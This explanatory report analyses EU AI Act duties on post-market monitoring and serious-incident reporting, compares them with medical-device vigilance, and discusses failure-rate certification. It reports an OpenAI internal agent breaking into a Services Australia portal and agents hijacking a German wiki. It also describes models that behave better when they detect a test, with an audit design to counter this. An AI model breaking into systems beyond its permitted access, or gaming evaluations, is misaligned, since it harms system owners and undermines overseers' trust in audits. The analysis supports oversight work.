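Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life and to check that the system still complies. Where relevant, the provider must also examine how the system interacts with other AI systems. CERRE considers this duty particularly relevant to linked systems like those in its hospital example. But a provider can only examine connections it knows about, and the hospital may have linked the systems itself.

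The provider describes its methods in a monitoring plan within the technical documentation. The original Act told the Commission to write a binding template for these plans. In 2026 the European Union replaced that requirement with guidance, including a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. This lets a provider adapt its plan to its product, but it will make it harder for authorities to compare providers. If one vendor of hiring tools counts complaints and another counts how often recruiters overrule the ranking, authorities can't tell from those figures which tool works better. A provider launching when the rules for listed uses apply will need its plan ready for the initial assessment, but the guidance is due only three months before then.

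Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system does not comply must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it, and tell its customers. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the cause and inform the authorities and any notified body that certified the system. Disabling software can take minutes, much less time than recalling an implant, which requires surgery. But after a serious incident, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hinder the investigation. It should therefore keep a copy of the faulty version, which may be impossible if the model belongs to another company.

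Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. An employer using a hiring tool must follow the instructions, monitor how the tool works and assign competent people to oversee it. If the employer suspects a serious risk, it must stop using the tool and inform the provider and the authorities. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, although an applicant may take longer than that to discover that something went wrong.

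Updates can make the overseers' job harder. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes how users learn when to trust a system and then keep relying on that experience after the system has changed. A recruiter may have learned that a score of 70 usually means a strong candidate, but that may no longer be true after the vendor retrains the tool. The update may not need a new conformity assessment, so nothing prompts the recruiter to reconsider. Ferrario and Hatherley suggest notifying users only of changes that exceed set thresholds, because people would soon ignore the notices if they received one for every update.

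Articles 72 and 73 began to apply on 2 August 2026, but they have little effect yet because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, along with Articles 20 and 26, do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The exemption for older systems with unchanged designs also covers monitoring and incident reports, so a vendor can keep selling an old hiring tool without any duty under the Act to check whether it still works.

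### Which incidents companies must report, and when

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. These include death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

In its draft guidance on these reports, the European Commission (2025) treats a malfunction as a cause if the harm would probably not have occurred without it, even if the effect was indirect. For example, if a triage tool underestimates how serious a patient's condition is and a doctor therefore delays treatment, the tool's provider may have to report the harm even though the doctor made the decision. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) expected the final guidance to apply from August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published it.

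Article 55 separately requires the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents. The code of practice sets deadlines for developers that sign it, and *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, lists them. All the periods in the table are maximums and generally start when the company becomes aware of the incident or of its product's involvement.

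| Incident | High-risk AI system | General-purpose model, under the code | Medical device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious threat to public health | No separate deadline | No separate deadline | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days | 10 days |
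| Other serious incidents | 15 days | 15 days | 15 days, or 10 for an unexpected serious decline in health |

A company can begin with an incomplete report. Under the code, it then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025). Developers must also watch the media, research papers and incident databases, and give users and outsiders a way to report problems.

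Providers of high-risk systems normally report incidents to the member state where they occurred, as the law firm Freshfields explains in *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). Under the 2026 amendment, providers of systems that the AI Office supervises report to that office instead. The office must then inform the authority in the country where the provider or its representative is based. If an American developer with a representative in Ireland supplies a hiring assistant that harms applicants in Poland, the amendment requires the AI Office to inform the Irish authority but does not expressly require it to inform the Polish one.

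### Medical device vigilance and unreported failures

The AI Act's deadlines are close to those for medical devices, but device makers have two further duties. They must report a statistically significant increase in minor incidents if it could alter the balance of a device's benefits and risks. They must also write periodic safety reports, at least yearly for the two highest risk classes and every two years for class IIa. A notified body reviews the reports on class III devices and implants.

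The AI Act requires neither. Suppose recruiters overrule a hiring tool's ranking in 4% of cases in January and 7% in June. The provider must analyse the increase, but may never have to report it to an authority, because no single disagreement is a serious incident. For AI that makes many small errors, a duty to report trends would probably reveal more than a duty to report individual incidents.

AI in medical devices remains subject to the vigilance rules for those devices. To avoid duplicate reporting, the EU AI Act requires separate reports about this AI only for breaches of fundamental rights.

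Experience with medical products also suggests that reports capture only a small share of failures. In 1986 the US General Accounting Office, Congress's audit office, found that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals were reported to the FDA, and that more serious problems were even less likely to be reported. Hospitals were not yet required to report deaths and serious injuries. In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of side effects from medicines and found that a median of 94% went unreported.

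The PIP implants may be another example. Their rupture rate was about 0.04% in the French figures that TÜV Rheinland cited, but a British expert group led by Bruce Keogh, then medical director of the National Health Service, estimated in 2012 that 6% to 12% ruptured within five years. Many of the implants in the French figures were newer, so the two rates are not directly comparable. Still, the gap suggests that surgeons reported only a small share of ruptures, some of which cause no symptoms.

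If users reported 1% of the hiring tool's 1,000 daily errors, the provider would receive ten reports a day and might think the tool is a hundred times safer than it is. The provider could instead have experts check a random sample of decisions. But with an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a sample of 500 decisions would contain no errors about 60% of the time. Random checks work well for common errors, but the provider may learn of rare ones only from complaints.

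### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, OpenAI's researchers asked an AI agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent was an internal version without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which is responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

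Documents presented to the Australian parliament show how slowly the news travelled, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026):

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
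| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | Prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime minister announces it | 97 |

OpenAI found the breach during a review of billions of agent runs. It then emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public, where the message went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese criticised both the delay and the choice of address.

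If the portal had belonged to a French ministry, Article 73 would not have required a report, because it covers high-risk systems on the EU market. OpenAI had not put this internal agent on the market, and research into medical spending is not one of the listed uses. The result would be the same after December 2027.

Article 55 is more likely to apply, if the agent ran on a model with systemic risk. That duty has existed since August 2025, but the AI Office could enforce it only from 2 August 2026. OpenAI has signed the code, which allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If OpenAI first learned of the breach on 12 August, its report would have been due by 17 August, 24 days before it emailed Services Australia.

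OpenAI could dispute this by arguing that the breach was not serious, since it found no evidence that the agent had taken personal data. That argument is weak because the agent had run commands on a government server without a password. The company might also rely on the Act's exemption for research before a model goes on the market, though it is already disputed whether that exemption applies to the other break-ins of summer 2026. For the actual breach in Australia, OpenAI could add that the Act defines systemic risk by its impact on the EU market.

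Even if Article 55 applied, OpenAI would have had to report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. If a developer's agent breaks into a computer, the AI Act does not require the developer to warn the computer's owner. The French ministry might have its own duty to report under data protection law, but the deadline for reporting would start only when the ministry learned of the breach. Requiring developers to warn victims directly would close this gap.

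A reporting deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach. A company that monitors its agents poorly learns of incidents later, so its reports are due later. The preamble to the code, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* edition, says that information may be lost by the time a developer notices an incident, so signatories agree to keep records beforehand. But the code sets no time limit for discovering a break-in. For agents with internet access, the AI Office could reasonably expect automatic checks for attempts to get past passwords or run commands on other people's servers.

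The code's duty to watch outside sources could also help in cases like an earlier incident involving a German wiki site. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hijacked the site and that the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks, so a strict deadline might have made more difference than better monitoring.

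### Certifying a failure rate with an expiry date

An incident report shows that something went wrong, but not how often. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) proposes making a claim about a system's failure rate instead of giving the usual verdict that it complies. For example, a company might claim with 97.5% confidence that its customer-service agent fails in fewer than 5% of tasks. The claim would apply only to one version of the agent and a stated mix of tasks, and would expire after a fixed number of uses. If monitoring revealed a problem before then, the company would switch to a fallback, such as human staff.

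With 400 test tasks, the agent would pass if it failed no more than 11, or 2.75%. This threshold is well below the 5% limit because the failure rate in a small sample can differ from the true rate by chance. Anyone relying on the claim would know what rate the company had promised and when the evidence expired. By contrast, the AI Act sets no failure rate and gives a provider's own assessment no expiry date. Certificates from notified bodies do expire, after at most four years for listed uses and five for regulated products.

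The company would have an incentive to describe an easy mix of tasks. In deVadoss's simulations of systems whose true failure rate was too high, companies that did so passed about 46% of the time, compared with 0.2% for those that described the mix honestly. A large enough penalty for departing from the mix seen in real use brought the pass rate back to about 0.2%. But somebody outside the company would have to see how the system is really used, and those records may contain personal data and trade secrets.

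A model that recognises tests can also pass an audit it should fail. If its true failure rate is 6% but it fails 60% less often whenever it detects a test, it can pass 74% of the time. deVadoss suggests that the auditor secretly select a random sample of real tasks in advance, publish a coded record of the selection so that it cannot change the sample after seeing the results, and grade the tasks afterwards. Because the tasks are real, the model has no test to recognise, and the chance of a false pass falls to 0.2%. An independent person must still be able to judge whether each task succeeded.

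Frequent updates also give unacceptable versions more chances to pass by luck. deVadoss simulated 24 successive assessments, or four years of updates every two months, with some versions exactly at the failure limit. Repeating the same test let at least one unacceptable version through in 23% of the simulations. Making the test stricter each time cut this to 1%, but only 21% of the acceptable versions passed. A third method approved 92% of the acceptable versions and kept the expected share of unacceptable versions among those approved below 5%. It still let at least one unacceptable version through in 34% of the simulations, so a regulator would have to decide whether it is worse to approve unacceptable versions or to reject acceptable ones.

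The cost of a fallback can outweigh the benefit of fewer failures. If an AI system fails in 8% of tasks and staff fail in 1%, switching to staff avoids seven failures per 100 tasks. According to deVadoss, the switch is worthwhile only if the extra cost of having staff do those 100 tasks is less than the harm from seven failures. An authority that counts only AI incidents would always favour switching the system off.

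All this evidence comes from simulations, and deVadoss did not test a real language model. The proposal would also treat any change to a version as a substantial modification, so correcting one sentence of a prompt would end the claim. The Act's approach to planned changes is more practical if the provider has set and tested limits for them.

The proposal would work best for a narrow task with clear right answers and enough cases to check. The provider of a general chat assistant cannot honestly state the mix of tasks for all its users. But a company that uses the assistant only to sort invoices could state its own mix and check a sample of the results. It could then make a claim about that use, though not about the assistant as a whole.

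### Harms that no single user can see

A low overall failure rate can hide a high rate for a small group. In another of deVadoss's examples, a system fails 15% of the time for a group that makes up 1% of cases and 2% of the time for everyone else. Its average failure rate is 2.13%, so it passes a 400-case test with a 5% limit about 85% of the time. That test includes only about four cases from the group. Testing the group reliably takes 312 cases from it, which would require a random sample of about 31,200. An auditor who can identify members of the group can select 312 directly.

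Individual employers face the same problem. The hiring tool wrongly rejects 14% of qualified men and 20% of qualified women, so an employer with 60 qualified applicants of each sex would expect it to wrongly reject about 8 men and 12 women. That difference could easily be chance. Across 100 such employers, the totals would be about 840 men and 1,200 women, a difference that chance could not plausibly explain. Applicants see even less than employers, because each knows only about their own rejection.

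Probably only the provider can combine these results, and it may not have the data. Employers rarely discover how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. A provider could ask recruiters to reassess a random sample of applications without seeing the tool's scores, although the recruiters may have the same biases as the tool. To look for ethnic discrimination, the provider would also need to know the applicants' ethnicity. The European Union now allows providers and deployers to process such sensitive data to detect bias, though this permission does not require employers to look for it. The processing must meet strict conditions and is allowed only where other data would not suffice.

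Article 73 also fits this kind of harm badly, because discrimination may emerge gradually from statistics rather than occur on a clear date, as a death does. The provider must decide whether a gap in outcomes between groups breaks the law before it knows whether it has anything to report, and it has reasons to delay that decision. The Commission could help by specifying how large a gap requires a preliminary report, even when the provider disputes that the tool discriminates.

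Equality bodies can obtain documents about a system through the market surveillance authority, but those documents will not include a comparison of how the system treats different groups unless someone has made one. If the documents are insufficient, the equality body can ask the authority to organise a test of the system. For example, testers could submit pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores. The applicants are invented, so the test does not require anybody's sensitive data. But testers may miss discrimination that works through other details, such as a career break, unless they vary those details too.
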